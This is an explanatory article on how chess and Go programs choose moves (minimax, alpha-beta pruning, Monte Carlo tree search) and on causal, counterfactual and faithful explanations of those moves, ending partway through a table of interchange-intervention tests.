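# Causal and counterfactual explanations of moves by game-playing AI

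## How does a game program choose a move?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. In 1997 IBM's engine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players. Engines on ordinary computers now reliably beat the best humans at chess. An engine outputs a move, usually with a numerical evaluation of the position and a line of expected play, but no reasons for the move. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen call such programs "silent experts" in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026).

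A player who wants to learn from a program's move, or check it, will ask why the program chose it over others. Researchers have tried two related kinds of answer: causal explanations, which identify what caused the move, and counterfactual explanations, which describe what the program would have played if the position, or something inside the program, had been different. Testing either kind requires knowing how the program chose its move, and programs use only a few main methods to do so.

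### Positions, plies and evaluations

In chess, two players, White and Black, take turns to move. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot escape, but many games end in a draw. A position is the whole state of the game at one moment, including where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and which special moves are still legal. A ply is one move by one player. Each legal move leads to a new position, and the opponent's replies lead from there to others. The game tree is the branching diagram of all these continuations. Its root is the current position, and its leaves are the positions where the branches end.

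A computer can search the whole tree for noughts and crosses. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, counts 5,478 legal positions and at most 362,880 sequences of moves. There are far more sequences than positions because different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, which chess players call a transposition. Chess has too many positions for a complete search. A position in the middle of a game offers about 35 moves, and the number of positions is usually estimated at 10⁴⁷. For Go, the figures are about 200 moves and 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

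A chess program therefore stops after some number of plies and estimates who stands better. That estimate is the evaluation, a number that engines traditionally give in pawns or in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. By an old convention a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, so an evaluation of +3.0 means an advantage about as large as an extra knight. For decades programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand, in the form

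h(s) = c₁·f₁(s) + c₂·f₂(s) + … + cₙ·fₙ(s)

Here s is the position, each f measures one feature of it, such as the material on the board, how freely the pieces can move or the safety of the king, and each c is the weight of that feature. Such a function scores only the current position, so it still counts a queen that the opponent is about to capture. Engines make up for this by looking ahead. Before they evaluate a leaf, they usually play out any pending captures in a short extra search.

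### Minimax on a small tree

Suppose the program has three legal moves, A, B and C, and looks two plies ahead, at its own move and the opponent's reply. The scores are in pawns, and positive scores favor the program.

| Program's move | Evaluation after each reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 +0.6, a2 +0.9 | +0.6 |
| B | b1 +3.0, b2 −2.0, b3 −1.5 | −2.0 |
| C | c1 +0.4, c2 +0.5 | +0.4 |

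Minimax assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. It therefore takes the minimum score over the replies to each move, then chooses the move with the highest minimum. The minimums here are +0.6, −2.0 and +0.4, so the program plays A. Move B could lead to the highest score in the tree, +3.0 after b1, but the opponent can reply with b2 instead. In a deeper tree, minimax alternates between minimum and maximum in the same way from the leaves up to the root.

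The principal variation is the line of best play for both sides, here A followed by a1. Engines report it with the move. The score of +0.6 is the evaluation of the position at the end of that line, two plies away, not of the position now on the board. The reply b2 is a refutation of B because it shows that B is worse than a move the program has already found. Similarly, c1 refutes C, but by a margin of only 0.2.

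The program's choice depends on the scores of the seven leaves. Minimax assumes that the opponent evaluates positions the same way the program does, and a single error in that evaluation can determine which move the program plays. For example, if the function had scored a1 at +0.3, the program would have played C.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Plain minimax examines all seven leaves, but alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. The program keeps track of alpha, the score it can already guarantee itself, and beta, the score the opponent can already limit it to in the current branch. Alpha starts at −∞ and beta at +∞. Once beta is less than or equal to alpha, the rest of that branch cannot affect the choice, so the program skips it.

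The program searches the small tree from left to right. Under A, it scores a1 at +0.6, and beta drops to +0.6. Alpha is still −∞, so the program must also check whether a2 is worse than a1. a2 is not worse, so A is worth exactly +0.6, and this value becomes alpha for the rest of the search.

Under B, beta starts again at +∞. The reply b1 lowers it to +3.0, which is still above alpha, and b2 lowers it to −2.0, which is below alpha. B can now yield at most −2.0, and the program can get +0.6 from A, so it drops B without examining b3. Under C, the first reply, c1, lowers beta to +0.4, which is also below +0.6, so the program drops C without examining c2.

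The program has evaluated five leaves and plays A, as before. The +0.6 for A is still exact, given the evaluations at the leaves, but the −2.0 for B and the +0.4 for C are now only upper bounds. If b3 had been −9.0, the run would have been identical. This limits what anyone can later learn from the search about the moves it rejected.

The order of the moves makes no difference to the answer and a large difference to the work. If the program had taken B first, then C, then A, each move would have improved on the one before, and it would have evaluated all seven leaves. For a tree with w moves in every position and a depth of d plies, minimax has wᵈ leaves to examine. With perfect ordering, Plaat shows, alpha-beta needs only

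w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With ten moves and six plies that is 1,999 leaves in place of a million. Programs approach this figure by searching to one ply, then to two, and so on, each time starting with the moves that came out best in the round before. They keep those moves, with their scores, in a large table of positions, which also saves them from searching a transposition twice. In strong programs the first move tried turns out to be the best one at more than 90 per cent of positions.

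Many engines save more computation by working out a full score only for the first move. They test whether each later move beats the best score so far, and if it does, they search it again to get its full score. On the small tree, such an engine would work out a full score for A but find only that neither B nor C is better.

Alpha-beta by itself never changes minimax's result, but an engine's other shortcuts can. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists many of those used in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free and open-source chess engine. One cuts a branch if the player to move would have too strong a position even after passing, on the assumption that passing is worse than any real move. Others make the search shallower for moves that seem unpromising and deeper for checks. The engine may therefore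 search one rejected move much more than another.

### Monte Carlo tree search

These methods did not work well in Go, which has too many moves per position and for which nobody had found a good, fast evaluation. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the root and follows a selection rule down the tree. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and estimates its value. It then adds one to the visit count of every move on the path and includes the estimate in each move's average. Early programs got the estimate by playing random moves from the new position to the end of the game and using the result. A typical search runs 1,000 to 10,000 simulations, according to Plaat.

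AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced the random games with a neural network for policy and value. Silver and colleagues write the network as (p, v) = f(s). Given a position s, it outputs a probability p for every move and a number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the probabilities as weighting the moves at a "first glance", before any search.

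AlphaZero started from random settings and the rules of the game, and learned both outputs by playing against itself. Apart from a term that keeps the network's parameters small, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π·log p

in which z is the actual result of the game and π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. So v comes to predict results, and p comes to predict where a search will spend its visits. A high probability for a move thus reflects what earlier searches favoured in similar positions.

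During a search, each simulation takes from every position the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N(parent) / (1 + N(move))

Q is the average value returned by earlier simulations through this move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the network's probability for the move. N(move) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, and N(parent) is the number that have passed through the position before it. The factor c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, while the second favours moves with a high probability and few visits. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the program flips the sign of v at every ply on the way back to the root.

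An example with invented numbers shows how the terms work against each other. Say that the network likes the look of B in the small tree and gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. After 16 simulations A has 5 visits, B has 9 and C has 2. The later simulations through B have run into b2, and the averages now stand at +0.15 for A, −0.10 for B and +0.10 for C, on the scale from −1 to +1. With c = 1 the rule gives:

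- A: 0.15 + 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.35
- B: −0.10 + 0.6 × 4/10 = 0.14
- C: 0.10 + 0.1 × 4/3 = 0.23

The next simulation goes to A. If the averages don't change, the four after it also go to A, which then has ten visits to B's nine.

That lead matters because the program normally plays the most visited move at the root, not the one with the best average. If the search had stopped after 16 simulations, the program would have played B, the move with the worst average of the three. Plaat explains that choosing by visits makes sense because a high average may rest on a few simulations, whereas a move collects many visits only if its average stays high. Training games are an exception. In them, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the root and draws its move at random in proportion to the visits. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes a variant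 in which the program switches to the most visited move after a fixed number of moves.

Implementations also differ in their settings. *AlphaViT* (2024) keeps c constant, while in the original AlphaZero it grows slowly as the search goes on. The chess program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts c at about 2.5, raises it to about 3.2 after some 20,000 visits, and treats every move as a loss until a simulation has tried it. Any of these settings could change which move the program picks when the choice is close, even though none of them is a fact about chess.

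This search also differs from minimax in that it averages scores. If simulations had visited the three replies to B once each, their average score in pawns would be about −0.17, whereas minimax gives −2.0. The average moves towards −2.0 only as the search concentrates on b2. Under the original selection rule, which uses no network, the values provably converge to those of minimax, but a real search stops long before that happens. Silver and colleagues see an advantage in averaging because the odd errors in a network's evaluations tend to cancel out over a large subtree, while minimax carries the largest of them up to the root.

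### Three kinds of player

Stockfish uses the oldest design, an alpha-beta search with an evaluation at the leaves. In 2016 the evaluation was still a weighted sum of hand-made features, so anyone could read off how many centipawns king safety or pawn structure had contributed. The developers have since replaced it with a small, fast neural network, which doesn't provide that breakdown. The search is still recognisably the one described above, with its bounds and principal variation.

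In the second design, a larger network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, both work this way. The network is slow, but its guidance means the search can examine far fewer positions. In 2017, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their 100 games.

The third kind does no search. Leela's network can play this way by processing the position once and playing the move to which it gives the highest probability. The version that Bhaskar and colleagues use has 240 million parameters in 15 layers and plays at a near-superhuman level without search. Other networks, such as Maia, learn to predict the move that a human of a given strength would make, so even their makers would not expect the network's preferred move always to be the best one.

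Language models can also choose moves, which they produce as part of a text. They may write out variations first, but no separate search procedure checks those lines. General-purpose models are much weaker than engines. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast online games. Their own model, QUEEN, reaches 2697. It connects Leela's network to a small language model, which writes an analysis and then gives a move, an expected line and an evaluation.

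Each design provides different information for explaining a move. If the program uses a neural network, this information includes the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers with access to the network can record the activations, and can also change them to see whether the move changes.

| Player | What produces the move | What remains for an explainer |
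|---|---|---|
| Search with an evaluation (Stockfish) | Minimax with alpha-beta pruning and other cuts | A score for the chosen move, bounds for most of the others, the principal variation, refutations |
| Network plus search (AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero) | Monte Carlo tree search under the selection rule | Visit counts, average values and network probabilities for each move, the most visited line, activations |
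| Network without search (Leela's network alone, Maia) | One pass through the network | Probabilities for the moves, in Leela's case also for win, draw and loss, activations |
| Language model without search (GPT-5.6-Sol, QUEEN) | Generation of a text that contains the move | The text, and activations if the model is open to inspection |

Programs that search usually keep only part of the search that produced a move. Plaat estimates that each entry in an engine's table of positions takes up to about 100 bytes. At 70 million positions a second, a minute of search could therefore fill about 420 gigabytes, but Stockfish had only one gigabyte for its table in its match with AlphaZero. Engines overwrite old entries during the search, so most of the search is lost by the time the engine moves, unless someone has logged it.

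## What does it mean to say why a move was played?

After 16 simulations, the Monte Carlo tree search on the small tree would have played B, even though the opponent can refute B with b2. There are three different true answers to why. The first is about the game, where B leaves the program three pawns ahead if the opponent replies b1, but two pawns behind after b2. The second is about the computation, where B had nine visits, more than A or C, and the program plays the most visited move. The third is about the training history, in which the network learned to give B a probability of 0.6 because the searches that trained it had favoured similar moves.

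A reason in the game is a fact about the position and its continuations that makes a move good or bad, whether or not any program has analyzed the position. A cause in the computation is a step or quantity in the program's run that made it output the move. The training history explains how the program got the parameters it used in that run. In a hand-written engine, the programmers' decisions take the place of training. Either kind of history affects a move only through the program it produced. If someone copied a trained network's parameters to a new machine and ran the same search with the same random numbers, the copy would play the same moves.

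In a strong program, the reasons for a move mostly match its causes, because search is meant to find out what each move leads to. They can still differ, and the move alone is not enough to tell when they do.

### A queen that comes out early

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett reports what the designer of one chess program said about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who had heard it could expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet Dennett points out that nothing in the rival program amounts to a statement that the queen should come out early. He takes the habit to be a by-product of the steps the program carries out.

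The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), asks what those steps might have been. He sets aside the dull possibility that the program writes itself a goal during the game, such as "deploy the highest-rated piece". Several other designs would produce the same habit:

- The program considers moves by its least valuable pieces first, and turns to the queen only if none of them scores well enough. Its evaluation rewards aggression, which suits the middle of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program gets to the queen too soon.
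- The program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents respond in a way that leaves the queen as the only piece able to protect the knights. Cummins remarks that bringing out the queen is then really the opponent's goal.
- The program contains an instruction to bring out the queen early. The programmer believed in this rule, but the program merely executes it. Cummins compares it to a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it without representing any rule about stretching.

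The designer's remark fits all three programs. A record of their games against strong players might not distinguish them, but changing something would. Lowering the reward for aggression should stop the behavior in the first program, weaker opponents should stop it in the second, and deleting one line should stop it in the third. So we can use the remark to predict how the program will play, but it doesn't identify what makes the program play that way.

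The second program also shows that a bad habit can consist of moves with good reasons. Once the knights are in trouble, protecting them with the queen may be the best move. The mistake was in the earlier tactics that endangered them.

### Deep Blue's rook move

On 3 May 1997, Deep Blue lost the first game of its match against Kasparov. On its 44th move, in a losing position, it moved a rook to d1. Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7, one square from becoming a queen, and IBM's team resigned.

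Murray Campbell, one of the three IBM scientists who built Deep Blue, says that a bug caused the rook move. In Stephanie Foo's radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), he recalls that the machine was calculating a move that would have prolonged the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a very bad move, which he calls random. Campbell had already told the story to the statistician Nate Silver, who published it in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Klint Finley's *Wired* article, citing Silver's book, gives a slightly different account, in which the machine picked a move at random because it could not select one, rather than dropping a move it had already found.

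*Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a chess forum thread, provides some further support for the bug. It quotes a book that is apparently *Behind Deep Blue*, the memoir of Campbell's colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu. The book mentions that "Joe", presumably the third builder, Joseph Hoane, had fixed the bug behind the last move of game one, but the quoted passage does not describe what the bug did. Elsewhere, the book describes a bug in a related machine, Deep Blue Jr, which gave up a pawn by playing a random move because of a fault in how it handled time.

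The evidence for Kasparov's reaction is weaker. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move. Silver, quoted in a radio essay by Andy Boyd (2015), argued that Kasparov took it as "a sign of superior intelligence", but those are Silver's words, not Kasparov's. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard asked Kasparov about the move and told Foo that it had no effect on him or his later play. Greengard said the shock came in game two, when Deep Blue ignored a trap and found a very strong move instead.

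Some retellings mix up the two games. Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan on a refined move of "defending while ahead", but this cannot be the rook move, because Deep Blue was losing when it played that. IBM published the machine's logs, as *Komodo 8*, a later ChessBase article on the match, notes. A log showing that the search ranked another move first until the last second would be better evidence than anyone's memory. Without such a log, there is good evidence for a bug but only Campbell's word that the choice was random, and the story that Kasparov saw depth in the move is second-hand and disputed.

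If Campbell is right, the rook move still had a cause, which was a faulty step that overrode the search. Nothing the rook could achieve on d1 played a part. Someone who looks for the point of such a move assumes that the program chose it because of something in the position. This is usually safe to assume with a strong engine, but here it would lead even a world champion to a reason that had nothing to do with the program's choice.

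### Dependence, intervention and cause

A simple test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and in 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea. When two separate events, C and E, have both happened, E depends counterfactually on C if E would not have happened without C. For Lewis, this is true if some possible world with neither C nor E is more like the actual world than any world with E but without C. C is a cause of E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E.

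The events have to be separate because some counterfactuals are true for reasons other than causation. Sam Baron, in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023), gives the example of a diamond, which would not be hard if its molecules did not form a tight lattice. The lattice constitutes the hardness and does not cause it. Similarly, a position would not be checkmate if the king had a safe square to go to, but having no safe square is part of what checkmate is. Many reasons in the game also follow from the rules, as a theorem follows from axioms, rather than being caused. They can affect a program's move only if some step in its run responds to them.

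The philosopher James Woodward defined causes in terms of interventions. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the others alone, as when a programmer overwrites a number in a running program. In the version Baron uses, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the set is held fixed at some value.

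The computer scientist Judea Pearl put these ideas into equations. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, write a structural causal model as

M = ⟨V, U, F, P(u)⟩

V is the set of variables the model explains, and U is the set of background conditions it takes as given. For each variable in V, F contains an equation that determines its value from other variables and the background. P(u) is the probability of each state of the background. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations unchanged. For a game program, U could contain the position, the settings and any random numbers, and V could contain the scores, bounds, visit counts and final move. The program's code supplies F, whereas researchers who study people or economies have to infer the equations from data.

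Joseph Halpern and Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning what caused an outcome on one particular occasion. Roughly, the outcome must depend on the cause once one holds certain other facts as they were. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set W of other variables, the outcome would not happen if one kept W at its actual values and set X to a different value.
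3. If X consists of several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test.

### Two replies that refute the same move

In the small tree, the program plays A, which scores +0.6, and rejects B, whose replies b1, b2 and b3 score +3.0, −2.0 and −1.5. The obvious explanation is that b2 refutes B, but neither b2 nor b3 passes the but-for test. Without b2, the opponent's best reply would be b3, which leaves B at −1.5, so the program would still play A. Removing b3 instead changes nothing, because the opponent would still have b2 and B would stay at −2.0.

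To find out whether b2 is nevertheless an actual cause, one has to write down a model. The simplest one describes the game. Let R2 be 1 if b2 refutes B and 0 if it does not, and define R3 in the same way for b3. With everything else in the tree unchanged, the equation for the move is:

- Move = A if R2 = 1 or R3 = 1, otherwise B.

R2 and R3 are both 1. Setting either one alone to 0 makes no difference, but setting both to 0 makes the program play B. By Halpern's 2015 definition, the two refutations together are the cause, and b2 is only part of it. Earlier versions of the definition allowed W to take values it did not actually have, under further restrictions, and they count b2 and b3 as separate causes. Under either approach, the two replies have the same causal status in the model.

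The alpha-beta search did not treat them alike. It examined b2, saw that B could not beat A, and dropped B before reaching b3. A model of the run therefore needs another variable, F3, which is 1 if the search examines b3 and finds that it refutes B:

- F3 = 1 if R2 = 0 and R3 = 1, otherwise 0.
- Move = A if R2 = 1 or F3 = 1, otherwise B.

In the actual run, F3 was 0. Setting R2 to 0 still does not change the move by itself, because the search then goes on to b3 and F3 becomes 1. But the definition allows one to hold F3 at its actual value, and if F3 stays at 0 while R2 is set to 0, the program plays B. So in this model b2 is an actual cause by itself, and b3 is not a cause.

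A programmer could carry out this test by removing b2 from the list of legal replies and making the search skip b3. The program would then have only the +3.0 after b1 and would play B. One might object that the program would never carry out this run without the intervention, since it always searches b3 when b2 does not refute B. But the test identifies the step that led the program to reject B in this run, even though another step would have led to the same result.

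That matters most when the step was faulty. Suppose b2 is harmless and the evaluation function scored it at −2.0 by mistake. Rejecting B was still correct, because b3 refutes it, but the program rejected B because of the error. A chess coach could explain the choice correctly by pointing to b3, but a programmer who wanted to know what happened in the run would need to know about b2.

The cause also depends on the order of the search. If the program had tried b3 before b2, it would have dropped B at b3 and never examined b2. The move and the reasons for it in the game would be the same, but b3 would be the cause. Plain minimax examines both replies, so it gives the symmetrical result again.

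Under Woodward's definition, whether b2 is a direct cause of the move in the model of the game depends on how one reads "fixed at some value". If b3 may be fixed at a value at which it does not refute B, changing b2 changes the move, so b2 is a direct cause. Baron takes "fixed" to mean fixed at the actual values, and then b2 is not a cause by itself, because changing it alone would not have changed the move in this game.

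### Why this move and not that one

Most people who ask why a program played A have another move in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton and the computer scientist Tim Miller both stress that explanations are contrastive, which means they answer "why P rather than Q?" Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. For Lipton, a good answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Having the turn to move does not explain why the program played A rather than B, because it could not have played either move out of turn.

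The answer depends on the foil, even in the small tree. The program played A rather than B because B, unlike A, allows the opponent a reply that leaves the program behind. It played A rather than C because A is 0.2 pawns better, though both moves leave the program slightly ahead. A learner told only that A was best would not learn that B is a blunder and C is nearly as good.

The same leaf can also be decisive for one contrast and irrelevant to another. The program would have played C if the evaluation function had scored a1 at +0.3, so the score of a1 passes the but-for test for why the program played A rather than C. But no score for a1 would make the program play B, because C is better than B whatever the score of a1.

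The effect of a1 on the move also depends on which change to a1 we imagine. Lowering a1's score to +0.3 changes the move, but removing a1 from the game does not, because the worst reply to A is then a2, at +0.9. "The program played A because of a1" is therefore incomplete without an alternative to compare a1 with. Lee and colleagues make the same complaint about the standard measure of a causal effect, which compares the outcome under an actual value x with the outcome under some other value x′, without a rule for choosing x′.

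### Do counterfactuals give causal understanding?

A common way to explain an AI system's output is to list changes to its input that would have led to a different output. In a 2022 review of such methods, Chou and colleagues objected that it was unclear whether these lists provide causal understanding, because nobody had systematically checked them against an account of what a cause is. Baron responds to this objection by testing the lists against Woodward's definition.

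Baron's main example is a bank's model that turns down a loan application. The applicant, Sara, learns that the model would have approved her if either her income or her savings had been 4,000 higher. Each change would reverse the decision with everything else fixed, so income and savings are both causes of the refusal. Sometimes the decision changes only if two inputs change together, such as income and marital status. The pair can then be treated as a single variable, which meets the definition of a cause, and Baron calls each input part of a cause. He concludes that a true counterfactual about the input always gives some causal information.

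A counterfactual explanation may not include every cause of a decision. The usual methods report only the smallest changes that alter the output, so they leave out causes that would need a larger change. Baron imagines a bank that wants to hide the influence of race on its decisions. The bank could choose a measure of distance that ranks any change of race as larger than the other changes that would reverse the decision, and race would never appear in the explanation. He proposes giving people a complete list of causes as well as a list of practical changes, but he admits that computing the complete list may not be feasible.

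A game program's input is the position. Suppose that a single enemy knight makes the refutations b2 and b3 possible, and that the program would play B if the knight stood elsewhere. By Baron's argument, the knight's square is then a genuine cause of the choice. A list of such causes can even account for both refutations, because moving the knight removes them both.

But Baron's argument covers only the step from input to output. Given the same depth, evaluations and way of breaking ties, plain minimax and alpha-beta choose the same move in every position, even though only minimax examines b3. No list of altered positions, however complete, can show which computation took place. Chou and colleagues' doubt therefore still applies to causes inside the run, and finding those requires a record of the run or interventions on it.

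Lee and colleagues try to give a complete account of the causes of an event, including those that work only in combination. Their example of where the but-for test fails has the same structure as b2 and b3. It is raining and the sprinkler is on, so the grass is wet, and it would still be wet without either one. Their solution is to change groups of variables together and to draw the alternative values from ordinary cases. For a group Z and an outcome Y, they define the natural total effect as

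NTE(Z) = Y − E[Y with Z set to the values it has in a randomly drawn case]

where E stands for the average over such cases. To divide the effect of a group among its members, they change the variables one after another, record how much each adds, and average over all possible orders. The result is a counterfactual Shapley value, named after a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members.

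On the small tree, let Y be 1 if the program rejects B and 0 if it plays B. Suppose that in ordinary positions each of the two replies refutes B half the time, independently of the other. Changing b2 alone has an effect of 0, because b3 still refutes B. Changing both has an effect of 1/4, the chance that neither reply refutes B in the randomly drawn case. Whichever reply is changed second adds the whole 1/4, so averaging over the two orders gives b2 and b3 1/8 each. If each reply refuted B in only one position in ten, they would get about 0.4 each. Lee and colleagues intend rarer refutations to get more credit, because people tend to regard unusual events as better explanations than normal ones, as when they attribute a forest fire to lightning rather than to oxygen.

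The calculation counts b2 as a cause, which the but-for test does not, but it gives b3 equal credit. The model of the run gives the same values as the model of the game, because the two yield the same move for every combination of R2 and R3. The values measure how much each reply matters to the choice, which may be what a coach wants. Unlike Halpern and Pearl's definition, they do not identify which reply made the search drop B.

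Lee and colleagues' two main experiments used image classifiers, not programs that search. In one, they trained two classifiers to recognise coloured digits, but converted the images to grey for the second so that colour could not affect it. Their method correctly gave colour no credit for the second classifier's answers. It also allowed for colour having no effect when the first classifier read a zero, since every zero in the images was white. An older method based on correlations gave identical explanations for the two classifiers.

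They also prove that, for variables with two values, observed frequencies alone give no information about the counterfactual Shapley values. A large collection of a program's games would therefore not establish how much b2 mattered. A researcher who has the program can change a score and run the search again, but the number of possible tests grows quickly. The seven leaves of the small tree already form 127 different groups. Deep Blue could calculate 200 million moves a second, as Kasparov's aide Greengard told Foo, so anyone explaining its choices by intervention would have to choose a few changes to try.

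## When is an explanation faithful to the computation?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. One example in the paper is a language program trained on human explanations to write a short justification for each of its decisions. It learns to write what a person would find natural, but nothing ensures that the text describes how it made the decision. This is most dangerous when someone acts on the text. For example, a judge might read a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

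Two more properties matter for games, because a claim about a position is true or false regardless of what the program did, and because many people consult engines to improve their play. Each property below comes with an example that has that property but lacks another.

- Faithful to the computation: the explanation correctly describes what produced the move. Many chess programs look up simple endgames in a ready-made table. "The table lists this move as the fastest win" is then a faithful explanation, but a learner gets no idea from it of how to win.
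- Correct about the game: what the explanation claims about the position is true. In the small tree, "B is bad because the opponent can reply b3" is correct. It is not a faithful account of why the alpha-beta search rejected B, because the search never examined b3.
- Useful to a learner: the explanation helps someone play better. A coach may explain a rook move by the old rule that rooks belong behind passed pawns, the pawns that no enemy pawn can stop any more. The rule helps beginners but has exceptions, so it can be useful in general and incorrect about the position on the board.
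- Plausible: people find the explanation convincing. A commentator could have written a persuasive account of Deep Blue's rook move to d1 as part of a deep plan. If Campbell is right about the bug, that account would be neither faithful nor correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the other three properties are easier to test than faithfulness but cannot substitute for it. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would need to understand the system already, and then they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the right answers does not work either, because a faithful explanation of a blunder has to describe how the program blundered. Measuring whether explanations help users perform better has a similar problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation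 marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) describes a program that turns the largest terms of Stockfish's chess evaluation into sentences. The evaluation had no term for checkmate, so Das and Chernova made a second version that also mentions captures, checks and checkmates, and gives these more weight than anything in the evaluation. Sixty non-expert players practised endgames over three days. Those who saw the second version's reasons went on to win significantly more unaided games than those who had practised with no help or with only the best move highlighted. Players who saw reasons from the evaluation alone did not do significantly better than either of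 those groups, but they also did not differ significantly from players who saw the extended reasons. Stockfish's search does recognise checkmate, so an added reason may also have been a cause of the engine's choice. The study did not set out to test this, and the players' results cannot settle it.

Parfenova (2026) finds in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* that a language model's explanation can sound plausible and fit the model's move even when the move is wrong.

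### A working criterion

An explanation of a game program's move is faithful if it names quantities the program used when choosing that move and correctly predicts how the move changes when someone changes those quantities.

An explanation that meets only one of these conditions can be badly wrong. For example, "the program played A because b1 scored +3.0" names a real step, since the search of the small tree did use that score. But it is a bad explanation, because the program would have played A whatever b1 scored.

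An explanation can predict a program's moves correctly and still not be faithful to its computation. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, though they do not endorse it. Minimax and alpha-beta are a counterexample, since they choose the same moves by different steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the system give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their internal steps also match. The explanation "It plays the move with the best worst case" is behaviourally faithful to both searches but doesn't specify which replies either one examined.

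The explanation "A beat C because a1 scored above c1" cites two scores that the run used, since the search compared them when it dropped C. The explanation also implies that the program would switch to C if a1 fell below c1's score of +0.4. We can test this by setting a1 to +0.3 and running the search again. A is now worth +0.3, b2 still refutes B, and c1 no longer refutes C. The search goes on to c2 and finds that C is worth +0.4. The program then plays C, so the explanation passes the test.

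The explanation "The program rejected B because of b3" is true of the game but unfaithful to the computation, because the program never scored b3 in the run. It would examine the same five leaves and play A whatever score b3 had.

An explanation that cites b2 is faithful only if it does not imply that the program would otherwise have played B. "The search dropped B at b2, and would have dropped it at b3 if b2 had been harmless" correctly states both where the search dropped B and what it would have done otherwise.

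### Causal abstraction

A branch of the theory of causal models makes this criterion precise. Causal abstraction specifies when a simple model is a true simplification of a complicated mechanism. Let L be a detailed causal model of the program's run, and let H be the explanation, written as a causal model with fewer variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

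τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the program, and Lᵢ is the program after that intervention. Run gives the values that all the variables then take. The map τ translates the program's values into those of the explanation, and ω translates interventions on the program into interventions on the explanation. We can change the program, run it and translate the result, or make the corresponding change in the explanation and work out what follows. If H is an exact abstraction, both methods give the same result for every intervention that ω covers.

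H needs only three variables to represent "A beat C because a1 scored above c1": the score of a1, the score of c1, and the move. In H, the move is A if a1's score is higher and C otherwise. The map τ takes these three values from the run and discards everything else.

The usual way to test such a claim is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the program on one input, the base, but replaces a chosen quantity with the value it takes on another input, the source. To test the role of a1, one could find a second position in which the program scores the corresponding reply at +0.3, then insert that score while the program searches the original position. Taking replacement values from real runs avoids numbers that the program might never produce. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these interventions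 after which the program and the explanation give the same output.

Suppose that other positions supply the six replacement scores below, and that the explanation citing b3 predicts B whenever b3 does not refute it.

| Explanation | Replacement score | Predicted move | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 scored above c1 | a1 = +0.3 | C | C |
| a1 scored above c1 | a1 = +0.8 | A | A |
| a1 scored above c1 | c1 = +0.2 | A | A |
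| a1 scored above c1 | c1 = +0.7 | C | A |
| b3 refutes B | b3 = −9.0 | A | A |
| b3 refutes B | b3 = +3.5 | B | A |

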